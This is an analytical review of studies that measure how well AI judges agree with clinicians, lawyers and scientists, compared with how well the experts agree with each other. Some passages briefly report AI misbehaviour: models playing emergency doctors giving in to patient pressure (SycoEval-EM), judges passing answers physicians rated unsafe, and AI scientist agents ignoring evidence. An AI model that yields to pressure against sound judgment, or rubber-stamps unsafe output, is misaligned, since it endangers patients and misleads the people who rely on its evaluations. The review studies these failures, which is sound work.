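In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) measured a judge's agreement with clinicians and the clinicians' agreement with each other. They recruited ten registered dietitians, who averaged 9.6 years of experience, and ten clinical psychologists, who averaged 15.2. For each field they wrote 25 prompts, on subjects such as managing a disease through diet, food allergies, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answered each prompt. The experts and the judge, GPT-4, chose the better of the two answers, which appeared in random order.

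| Overall preference | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate, judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Match rate, judge told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Match rate, two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Corrected for 50% chance, judge and experts | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Corrected for 50% chance, judge told to act as an expert | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Corrected for 50% chance, two experts | 0.50 | 0.44 |

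The judge's raw agreement with experts was 85% of the expert baseline in dietetics and 83% in mental health. A coin toss would match an expert on half of the pairs, and correcting for this 50% chance agreement, as Bennett's S does, lowers the ratios to 56% and 45%. The corrected ratios are more informative because they compare the judge's improvement over a coin toss with a second expert's. Chance agreement may be higher than 50%. If the judge and the experts each preferred GPT-4o's answer on 65% of pairs, they would match on 54.5% by chance, and the dietetics ratio would fall from 56% to 46%.

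The real gap was probably even wider. The judge's overall figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers scored it once per prompt against the ten experts' combined verdict, which is easier to match than an individual's. By the formulas for two labels, experts who match each other on 75% of pairs would match the majority on roughly 75% to 85%, which is the range to compare with the judge's 64%. But with 25 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 64% runs from about 45% to 83%, so the result in either field would be weak evidence alone.

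### What the judge and the experts disagreed about

The experts and the judge also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate or better suited to the individual.

| Judge's match rate with experts | Dietetics | Mental health | Dietetics, told to act as an expert | Mental health, told to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional standards | 80% | 64% | 80% | 73% |
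| Accuracy | 56% | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 67% | 44% | 67% |
| Clarity | 55% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Educational context | 55% | 60% | 45% | 70% |

The five categories share fifty questions, or about ten each, so one changed verdict moves a category's figure by about ten points. The drop from 70% to 40% for clarity may reflect only three verdicts. The expert baseline covers only overall preference, so we can't tell whether the 55% for clarity in dietetics reflects a poor judge or a question on which dietitians also disagree.

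The experts' written explanations show that they looked first for errors and possible harm. One dietitian rejected an answer that blamed carbohydrates alone for a health risk, and another wanted a person with diabetes to be warned about the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the prompt or the answer.

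The experts and GPT-4 also judged clarity differently. The experts usually preferred short, well-organised answers in plain language, and one psychologist worried that too much information could distress a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. The experts and GPT-4 agreed more on tone and on advising people to see a professional. These differences are consistent with the low agreement scores, which the experts' own inconsistency cannot explain.

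Szymanski and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had learned the preferences of ordinary users, so they asked ten lay people per field to compare the same answers. GPT-4 matched the lay users on 80% of pairs in both fields. Telling it to act as an expert lowered this to 76% in both, while raising its agreement with the experts. They report a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between lay users and experts, but with 25 prompts, the gaps of 16 and 20 points give p-values of about 0.2 and 0.1. Their lower p-value may come from counting every person's rating as independent, even though all ten people in a group rated the same pairs. They also don't report how often lay users agreed with each other, which could be higher or lower than the experts' figure.

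GPT-4 was already an old model when the study appeared, and much stronger judges have since replaced it. The study is good evidence that clinicians notice things a judge can miss, but weak evidence about how large the gap is today.

### Rubric items

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) gives the judge a narrower task. For 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote criteria such as whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance, and gave each one positive or negative points. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, one at a time.

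To validate GPT-4.1's decisions, OpenAI had physicians make the same ones for 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 labels from 186 physicians on 29,511 items, most of which were labeled by two physicians. An item is one criterion applied to one answer.

The validation compares GPT-4.1's label with every physician's label on the same item. It compares physicians with each other in the same way, with each serving in turn as rater and reference. Both results are macro F1 scores, so the "met" labels, which make up 77% of the total, don't dominate. The comparison is fair because it scores both GPT-4.1 and the physicians against individual physicians.

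GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries in Google's search results, repeated the test on 3,000 items and got 0.707. The physicians' scores against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. Two physicians disagreed on about 22% of items, and 77% of labels were "met", which implies an overall score of about 0.69 for the physicians. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with a physician about as well as a second physician would.

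Difficulty varied moderately by theme. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of items about whether a model should ask for missing context, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. A single overall score would therefore make a judge look better than it is if most of its test items were about expressing uncertainty.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that physicians' disagreement caps the score a judge can reach, but they mistake the physicians' agreement with each other, which is the baseline, for the ceiling. If two physicians match on 78% of items, the best possible judge would match a physician on between 78% and 87%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the items.

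*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, replacing foreign emergency numbers, medicines and guidelines. Two physicians checked each answer against its criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items that had identical wording for both, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756. A team that included physicians then settled the disagreements, producing reference labels for 997 items.

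Five recent models, in nine configurations, scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against this agreed label. Hisada and colleagues note that all nine beat the 0.756 that the two physicians scored against each other, but that figure doesn't measure the physicians against the agreed label. When measured that way, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than every judge. Those scores are inflated, because the physicians' own votes helped determine the label. If the physicians' errors were independent and the team always settled disagreements correctly, a third physician would have scored about 0.84. By that estimate, the best judges are about as good as one physician, and the weakest is slightly worse.

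A check on the original English data supports this more cautious reading. On 412 HealthBench items, judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against individual physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. With the same kind of reference for both, the judges were behind by more than five points. The sample is small, but the result shows how much the choice of reference can matter, since the judges beat the physician baseline only when they had the easier reference.

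The judge's size and reasoning effort didn't matter much in the Japanese study. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, scored highest with its reasoning switched off, and GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest. All nine judge configurations were stricter than the reference.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), from China, is the largest comparison. Two separate groups of physicians checked 11 models' answers to 250 cases, judging each answer against 30 criteria, for a total of 82,500 decisions per group.

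| Comparison | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The two physician groups | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 and a physician group, average | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B and a physician group, average | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' decisions, average | 0.826 |

GPT-5.1 and the much smaller, untrained Qwen3-8B were both close to the baseline. GPT-5.1 disagreed partly because it was stricter. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A more lenient threshold might have brought it closer to the physicians even with the same medical knowledge.

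Training raised Qwen3-8B to five points above the baseline, as expected of a judge that learns the answer most physicians would give. The test answers came from models absent from the training data, but apparently responded to the same 250 cases. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning how these physicians read these criteria, and the gain might shrink on new cases.

Agreement between physicians also depended on which model had written the answers. Agreement between the two groups was 0.837 on answers from DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.706 on those from Kimi K2.5. The answers that were hardest to grade were often broadly plausible but did not state an emergency threshold, a limit on a medicine or a follow-up plan. Physicians disagreed about whether to count the missing point as implied. Expert agreement on one model's answers may therefore be the wrong baseline for a judge that grades another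 model's answers.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians checked the answers to 159 items. The researchers scored each physician against the shared label of the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. This is the right design because no physician helps set the reference they are scored against, but the rule for accepting the judge is weak. The judge passes if the confidence interval around its score includes the physicians' average, so passing is easier in a smaller study, where the interval is wider.

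### Checks against a transcript

AI judges and clinicians agree best when the answer is plainly visible in the text. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), language models played emergency doctors, and the main question was whether they gave in to pressure from a simulated patient. Two physicians and a panel of three AI judges labelled 95 conversations. The physicians differed on only three conversations, giving a kappa of 0.936. The panel's majority verdict had a kappa of 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other.

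The physicians disagreed so little that a judge could hardly do better, and the result is convincing despite the small sample. But the same panel did worse on a less obvious label, for conversations in which the model avoided the issue. One physician applied it to five conversations and the other to ten, while the panel never used it. These cases were rare, so the failure barely affected the main result.

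### Open judgments of notes and conversations

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of 35 tests of medical language models, is often cited as evidence that AI judges can surpass clinicians. It used a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to score answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, then averaged the jury's nine ratings. Twenty clinicians rated some of the same material on the same scales, with at least two per item.

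| ICC | Items | Jury and clinicians | Two clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes written from doctor–patient conversations | 31 | 0.305 | 0.458 |
| Answers to patients' questions | 25 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Both together | 56 | 0.474 | 0.426 |

The headline result is that the jury agreed with clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.474 to 0.426). However, Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the clinicians' average rating and the clinicians only with each other. Both figures are ICCs for the average of two raters, and the single-rater equivalents are about 0.31 for the jury and 0.27 for two clinicians. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a clinician would then correlate at about 0.34 with the average of two others, slightly more than the jury's 0.31, so the jury's lead disappears when both are compared with an average rating.

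The data are too sparse to show whether the jury is worse than the clinicians. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's combined ICC runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The clinicians' figure is an average over pairs of clinicians, and a pair needed only two items in common to count. On the clinical notes, ROUGE-L, a simple measure of word overlap with a reference text, had a higher ICC with the clinicians (0.445) than the jury did, but with only 31 items, this difference could also be due to chance.

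*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) also concerns clinical notes, but tests how well a language model writes rubrics. OpenAI's o3 wrote one for each case, and the study compared the resulting rankings of notes with those of clinicians. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

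In the first four experiments, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between clinicians and the model. In the last three, the figures were 0.38 to 0.43 and 0.42 to 0.46, so the model agreed with clinicians at least about as much as they agreed with each other. Most of this change came from a drop in agreement between clinicians, which fell by about 0.12 using the midpoint of each range, while the model's agreement with them rose by about 0.05. The notes had become better and more alike, which made them harder to rank. According to the study, this should also have lowered the model's agreement, so the rise probably reflects better rubrics. But a reader who saw only the last three experiments would greatly overestimate the improvement.

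Agreement on ratings of whole conversations can look much higher if the measure is lenient. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that deal directly with patients, counts two scores as agreeing if they are at most one point apart. Its jury agreed with clinicians on 79% to 93% of ratings, depending on the quality rated, and clinicians agreed with each other on 63% to 93%. For how well the agent judged urgency, the jury agreed with clinicians more often than clinicians agreed with each other (84% against 70%). The jury's agreement with clinicians was lowest for clinical safety. When most scores are close together, even a judge that gives the same score every time can reach high agreement on this measure, so these results are weak evidence of whether the jury can recognise a bad conversation.

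### Counselling and safety

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) has a much larger set of ratings than Szymanski and colleagues had. It contains 2,000 evaluations by 100 mental health professionals, covering 100 patients' questions with four answers to each and five experts per answer. Researchers can therefore hold one expert out and compare both that expert and a judge with the other four. The judges rated the models' answers higher than the experts did and overlooked safety problems that the experts had flagged, and adding more experts would not correct these errors.

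Other studies have found the same leniency. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a test of decision support in paediatrics in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded scale of safety, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The paper also describes a study in which judges could barely tell complete answers to patients from incomplete ones. Even when a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they rarely named the same omission. A judge can therefore give the same label as the experts but for a different reason, much as GPT-4's explanations differed from those of the dietitians.

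In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians assessed whether 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately. They agreed on 74% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.47. All four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. On the rubric items, however, judges were stricter than physicians in Japan, and GPT-5.1 was also stricter in China. Judges can be strict about whether an answer states a required point and still be lenient about whether it is safe, so researchers need to check on each task whether judges are too strict or too lenient.

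### How the results differ by task

The table below brings together the main results. Since the statistics differ, only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Task | Study and statistic | Judge and experts | Two experts | Same kind of reference for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check against a transcript | *SycoEval-EM*, kappa | 0.936 to 0.957 | 0.936 | Yes |
| Rubric items | HealthBench, macro F1 | 0.709 | About 0.69 | Yes |
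| Rubric items | *ClinConsensus*, macro F1, untrained judges | 0.759 to 0.777 | 0.772 | Yes |
| Rubric items | Hisada and colleagues, macro F1 | 0.795 to 0.851 | 0.756 | No, agreed label for the judges |
| Ranking of notes | *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tau, early experiments | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.47 to 0.57 | Yes |
| Ranking of notes | The same, later experiments | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.38 to 0.43 | Yes |
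| Quality of notes and answers | Bedi and colleagues, ICC | 0.47 | 0.43 | No, clinicians' average for the jury |
| Overall preference | Szymanski and colleagues, match rate | 60% to 64% | 72% to 75% | Probably not |

Judges did best on the transcript check, where clinicians also agreed with each other almost perfectly. On rubric items, general-purpose judges were usually close to a single physician, and only a judge trained on physicians' decisions clearly beat the baseline in a fair comparison. Results varied most on open judgments, where judges were behind the baseline in some comparisons and level or slightly ahead in others.

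Differences between the studies may partly explain this pattern. The rubric studies are mostly recent and have hundreds or thousands of items, while the studies of open judgments are often small and some used older judges. A rubric also leaves the judge less to decide, because physicians have already decided what a good answer should contain. A judge that applies such a rubric as well as a physician could still miss a serious error that no criterion mentions.

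### Why clinicians disagree

If clinicians often disagree with each other, an AI judge that agrees with them only as often as they agree among themselves may be adequate or nearly useless, depending on why they disagree. The question may have been unclear, or the clinicians may have followed different schools of practice or rated inconsistently.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes in the HealthBench data. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the prompts by their type of uncertainty:

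| Uncertainty in the prompt | Items on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical evidence itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians agreed with each other as much on unsettled medical questions as on settled ones, perhaps because they could agree that an answer should acknowledge the uncertainty. But missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement. If a prompt doesn't mention whether a patient is pregnant, for example, two physicians may make different assumptions and grade the same answer differently.

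Unclear questions explain only a small part of the disagreement. The type of uncertainty accounted for about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and the choice of criterion for 4% to 7%. But these 34 criteria were probably clearer than most, because physicians had agreed on them. When Hisada and colleagues reviewed criteria written for single conversations, over a third of the problems they corrected were faults in the original HealthBench rubrics. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication, and another penalised correct first aid.

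If the question is unclear, a judge that reaches the baseline has at best guessed which reading most experts would choose. A better judge would not fix missing facts or a rubric that contradicts itself. Researchers should add the facts or rewrite the criterion, then measure both kinds of agreement again.

Different schools of practice are a more likely explanation in mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses on eight qualities. The psychiatrists used the same rubric and instructions, but their intraclass correlations were only 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where the stakes are highest, and least about ADHD.

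Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists applied different but coherent principles. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. On one quality, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as structured disagreement. Alpha can also be negative when raters rank the responses similarly but one scores much more harshly than another, so the statistic alone doesn't prove that the psychiatrists had opposing views. The interviews are better evidence of that, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

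Averaging experts' scores is risky when the experts belong to different schools. If one psychiatrist gives a 5 to a directive response to a suicidal user and another gives it a 1, a judge that gives it a 3 will match their average but reflect neither view. Researchers should report the judge's agreement with each expert separately. They may also need to decide on clinical grounds which approach the judge should follow, because agreement statistics can't settle that question.

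Inconsistent rating is the hardest cause of disagreement to identify in these studies, because few had a clinician rate the same answer twice. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the residual 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to chance. That figure overstates the disagreement because it also includes real differences between good and bad answers. The rate at which two physicians differ implies that disagreement about the same item makes up about 61% of the total variance.

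Chance could account for much of that 61%, though how much is unknown. In a breast biopsy study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who looked at the same borderline slides a second time repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases. They were not necessarily careless, since a borderline case can reasonably look different on another day.

If clinicians disagree mostly by chance, a judge that tracks their shared view should score well above a low baseline of agreement between clinicians, and equalling that baseline would be a modest achievement. Having each clinician rate as few as 50 items again after a few weeks would help separate chance from lasting differences of opinion, and would cost far less than recruiting a new panel.

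## Head-to-head studies in law, science and professional work

Lawyers, like psychiatrists, can mark the same answer very differently. Nagl and colleagues cite a German study in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams from 0 to 18 points, with 4 points needed to pass. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.5 points apart. An AI judge that marks legal work is therefore compared with a low level of agreement between experts, which is easy to match but hard to interpret.

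### Swiss law exams

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. On open questions, an AI judge compares the model's answer with the professor's solution and gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When a model relied on the wrong article to answer a sample question about whether a Swiss statute applied to an arbitration clause, the judge gave it 0.2. The main judge uses the lowest of the scores given by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B.

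To check the judge, three of the paper's coauthors, all with Swiss master's degrees in law, independently marked 50 AI answers from 0 to 10. Each spent about ten hours on the marking.

| Pair of experts | Pearson correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.74 |
| Second pair | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.96 |
| Third pair | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.14 |
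| Average | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.95 |

All these figures compare experts with each other, so the average kappa of 0.49 is an expert baseline, not a score for the judge. The third pair had the highest correlation but the largest gap. Those two experts ranked the answers similarly, but one was probably stricter or used the scale differently.

Fan and colleagues report the alternative annotator test for the judge with a margin of zero, so the judge had to do better than the experts. The test leaves out each of the three experts in turn and compares how close the judge and the left-out expert come to the average of the other two. The judge was closer by 36 to 14, 34 to 16 and 37 to 13, and all three results were statistically significant.

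These wins show that the judge was usually closer to the average of the other two experts than the third expert was, but they don't show that it was close. Suppose each expert's score is the answer's true score plus a random error from a normal distribution. A judge that always gave the true score would win only about 70% of these comparisons, because the average of two experts also contains error. It would win 70% whether experts typically erred by 2 points or by 0.2, so the same win rate could occur in a field where experts nearly agree or in one where they differ widely. In this study, two experts differed by about 2 points out of 10, so a judge could beat them and still make large errors in individual grades.

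The judge's 68% to 74% is about as high as a perfect judge would be expected to score, which is a reason for caution. With 50 answers, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a judge with errors half as large as an expert's, which would win about 62%, also fits the data. Three features of the study may also have helped the judge:

- The wins and losses add up to 50 for every expert, so the count includes no ties. But on a scale of whole points, the judge and an expert would sometimes be expected to give the same score. If the researchers credited such cases to the judge, its lead is too large.
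- The researchers tried 12 judges and combinations of judges on the same 50 answers, and chose the cheapest combination that beat all three experts. Some of its success may be luck that would not recur on new answers.
- The experts belonged to the team that built the benchmark, and they saw the judge's instructions before marking. Lawyers from outside the team might have agreed with the judge less.

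Taking the lowest score may work mainly by correcting the models' leniency. Used on its own, GPT-4o scored answers 1.19 points higher than the experts' average. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each failed the test even with a margin of 0.15, but the lower of their two scores passed with that margin.

The judges look less impressive when measured by correlation. If experts' scores correlate with each other at 0.70, a fourth expert's scores would correlate at about 0.78 with the average of the other three. The scores of the four individual models that Fan and colleagues examined correlated with that average at 0.72 to 0.84 on the 37 German answers and 0.88 to 0.94 on the 13 English ones. So the models were about as good as a fourth expert on the German answers. They may have been better on the English ones, but 13 answers are too few to be sure.

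### German law exams

The German benchmark BenGER allows a similar comparison for answers written by people. Nagl and colleagues chose three solutions to each of 15 exam cases: one by a person working alone, one by a person using AI, and one by a language model. Three graders marked each of the 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. They used the same rubric as the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini.

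The ICC was 0.63 for a single grader, which is the expert baseline, and 0.84 for the average of three graders. The single-grader ICC was 0.71 for solutions by people working alone, 0.69 for those by language models and 0.46 for those by people using AI. The last figure may be lower because the solutions in that group were more alike in quality.

The judge's scores correlated with the graders' average at 0.76 on the 30 solutions written by people, with or without AI, and at 0.64 on the 15 written by language models. Based on the ICCs, a fourth human grader would correlate with that average at about 0.73 on all 45 solutions and 0.77 on the language models' solutions. These estimates may be slightly low, because the ICC also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. The judge agreed with the graders about as well as another grader would on people's solutions, and apparently less well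 on the language models' solutions. But with only 15 solutions by language models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.64 correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.87.

The judge's pass/fail decisions agreed with the graders' average at a kappa of 0.60 for solutions written by people and 0.40 for those written by AI. Nagl and colleagues measured the graders' agreement with each other using the ICC, not this kappa, so neither figure can be compared directly with it. The kappa could be lower for AI solutions because the judge assessed them less accurately or because they were closer to the pass mark.

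They also ran the alternative annotator test on six judges, with a margin of 0.15. A judge needed to beat at least three of the five graders to pass.

| Judge | Graders beaten, people's solutions | Graders beaten, AI solutions | Points above graders' average, people's solutions | Points above graders' average, AI solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −2.1 | 1.4 |
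| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.8 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 8.7 | 16.7 |

Two of the six judges passed the test on people's solutions, and none passed it on AI solutions. The sample sizes explain part of the difference, so the result doesn't establish that all six are worse at marking AI work. Each grader had marked at most 21 of the people's solutions and 11 of the AI solutions, far fewer than the 50 to 100 items the test usually needs.

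The pass and fail verdicts can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on people's solutions, where it did at least as well as the grader in 54% of comparisons, but failed on AI solutions, where it did so in 64%. It beat one grader on eight of nine AI solutions and another on seven of nine, but only the first result was statistically significant. GPT-5.4-mini did seem to do worse on AI solutions, where its share fell from 61% to 40%.

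The passes are equally fragile. When Nagl and colleagues left out two solutions that Opus failed to score, GPT-5.4-mini beat four graders instead of three. They call the two passes a promising direction, not an established result.

The judges' leniency may matter more than the test results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored people's solutions about 7 points out of 100 higher than the graders did, but scored AI solutions 18 points higher. A benchmark that used it to compare AI with law students would favour the AI by about 11 points. The choice of judge matters much less for ranking AI systems against each other. The other five judges ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97.

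The two law benchmarks also differ in whether judges agree more closely with experts on AI or human answers. Fan and colleagues validated their judge only on AI answers, and experts found that judges' scores matched their own less closely on answers written by people. In the German study, GPT-5.4-mini agreed more closely with experts on the human answers. A judge validated on only one kind of answer therefore needs another check before it marks the other kind.

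### Research reports and scientific reasoning

The experts in *The Alien Space of Science* agreed with each other even less than the lawyers did. An automated research system had turned ideas into experiments and written reports on them, and the judge, GPT-5.5, chose the better of two reports. The researchers recruited 50 people online who had graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, and five people judged each pair. The judge agreed with an individual's verdict 68% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 58% of the time.

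The judge also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Together, these figures reveal how high any judge could have scored. Five people can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and only two combinations of splits over the ten pairs fit all three published results:

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of reports with a 5–0 vote | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs of reports with a 4–1 vote | 6 | 0 |
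| Pairs of reports with a 3–2 vote | 3 | 7 |
| Highest possible match rate for a judge | 76% | 72% |

The judge's 68% was therefore only 4 to 8 points below the theoretical maximum for these votes. The experts were so divided that even a better judge could not have scored much higher.

The experts' 58% agreement with each other is also close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. With ten pairs of reports, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. The judge's 68% agreement with them is stronger evidence that their choices were not random. If the experts' 50 verdicts had been coin tosses, the judge would have matched at least 34 of them less than 1% of the time. The experts and the judge thus seem to have responded to some of the same qualities in the reports, but it is unclear whether these were scientific merit or something more superficial, such as fluent writing.

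The opposite problem arises when experts agree on almost everything. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how AI agents reason during scientific tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each agent's work as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and linked related steps. Three experts then checked its annotations of 25 of the 626 records. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time.

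The model's lead says little about its quality, because it follows almost entirely from how the check worked. The experts appear to have marked each annotation as correct or incorrect, and they marked nearly all of them correct. The 95.7% is then simply the share of annotations that they accepted. If each expert had rejected 4.3% of the annotations at random, two experts would have agreed on

0.957² + 0.043² = 91.8%

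The model would therefore have led by about four points even if the rejections had been meaningless. The experts' Cohen's kappa was only 0.067, so they rarely rejected the same annotations. One expert rejected 13% of the links between steps, while another rejected only 0.2%. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer PABAK, which was 0.853, because so many annotations were correct. But PABAK only rescales the match rate, so it cannot show whether the experts recognised the same errors.

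A check of existing annotations also can't reveal the ones that Claude missed, and several of the study's main findings depend on links being absent. For example, the researchers report that agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of records. If Claude overlooked a link between a piece of evidence and a later conclusion, the agent would seem to have ignored that evidence. To test for this, the experts would have to annotate some records without seeing Claude's annotations.

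The benchmark of scientific laws discussed earlier falls between these two extremes. Its judge agreed with the experts' combined label at kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of agreement between pairs of experts, but a combined label is easier to match than a single expert's.

### Professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers a wider range of work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and require documents, spreadsheets, slides and other deliverables. Experts from each occupation compared deliverables without knowing whether a person or a model had made them, and an automated grader made the same kind of comparison.

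OpenAI scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and calculated agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two raters' scores. Agreement was therefore 1 when both raters chose the same winner and 0.5 when only one of them called a tie. On this measure, average agreement was 66% between the grader and experts and 71% between experts.

Random guessing would score 50%, so the automated grader achieved about three quarters of an expert's improvement over chance. The comparison also excludes tasks the grader could not handle, such as those that require internet access. A company using the grader would still need experts to grade those tasks.

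The result was closer in *PRBench*, the professional reasoning benchmark described earlier, where the best judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. One difference is that *PRBench* gave its judges criteria to check, while *GDPval* asked for an overall preference. In the health studies, judges also came closer to expert-level agreement on rubric items than on overall preferences.

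### Reading the results side by side

The table below brings together the main results. The intervals and baselines for the law studies are rough calculations from the published figures.

| Field and study | Raters and items | Statistic | Judge and experts (95% interval) | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss law, Fan and colleagues | 3 experts, 50 answers | Share of comparisons won by the judge | 68% to 74% (54% to 84%) | 50% for an equally good expert |
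| Swiss law, Fan and colleagues, individual models | 3 experts, 37 German answers | Correlation with the experts' average | 0.72 to 0.84 (0.52 to 0.92) | About 0.78 |
| German law, Nagl and colleagues, people's solutions | 5 graders, 3 per solution, 30 solutions | Correlation with the graders' average | 0.76 (0.55 to 0.88) | About 0.73 |
| German law, Nagl and colleagues, AI solutions | 5 graders, 3 per solution, 15 solutions | Correlation with the graders' average | 0.64 (0.19 to 0.87) | About 0.77 |
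| Research reports, *The Alien Space of Science* | 50 experts, 5 per pair, 10 pairs | Match rate | 68% (54% to 80%) | 58% |
| Scientific reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues | 3 experts, 25 records | Match rate | 95.7% | 92.6% |
| Scientific laws, validity only | 5 experts | Kappa | 0.82, with the combined label | 0.82 to 0.91, between individuals |
| Work in 44 occupations, *GDPval* | Experts from each occupation | Match rate with half credit for some ties | 66% | 71% |
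| Professional reasoning, *PRBench* | 2 experts, 101 tasks | Kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |

Ranking the judges by the fourth column would be a mistake. The study of scientific reasoning has the highest figure but some of the weakest evidence, because almost every annotation received the same mark, so chance alone would produce about 92% agreement, compared with 50% on the research reports. The choice of statistic also matters within a single study. The Swiss experts' agreement is 0.70 when measured by correlation but 0.49 by weighted kappa.

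To find out which judge is best, researchers would have to run them all on the same items. Ranking the judges by their gaps from the baseline would not be enough, because a gap of three points means something different when experts match on 93% of items than when they match on 58%. Gaps in kappa and correlation also depend on the mix of items, as described earlier. Each row can still show whether a judge did better or worse than its own experts, if both figures use the same kind of reference.

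### Why a judge passes more easily when experts disagree

How well a judge does against experts depends on how good the experts are as well as how good the judge is. Suppose the true scores of answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the random errors in a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The table uses the Swiss study's comparison to show how this judge would do against three different panels.

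| Standard deviation of each expert's errors | Correlation between two experts | Correlation between the judge and an expert | Comparisons won by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.86 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 1.5 points | 0.74 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 3 points | 0.41 | 0.55 | 62% |

The judge's accuracy never changes, but its agreement with the experts is lower than their agreement with each other when they are careful, and higher when they are inconsistent. Its correlation with the experts falls from 0.80 to 0.55 as it moves above that baseline. A researcher who checked only whether the judge exceeded the baseline would prefer the result from the worst panel.

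The two studies that asked for overall preferences fit this pattern. The judge agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other on the research reports, where experts agreed 58% of the time, and less often on *GDPval*, where they agreed 71% of the time. But the studies also used different judges and tasks, so these two results are not enough to show that the experts' disagreement was the cause.

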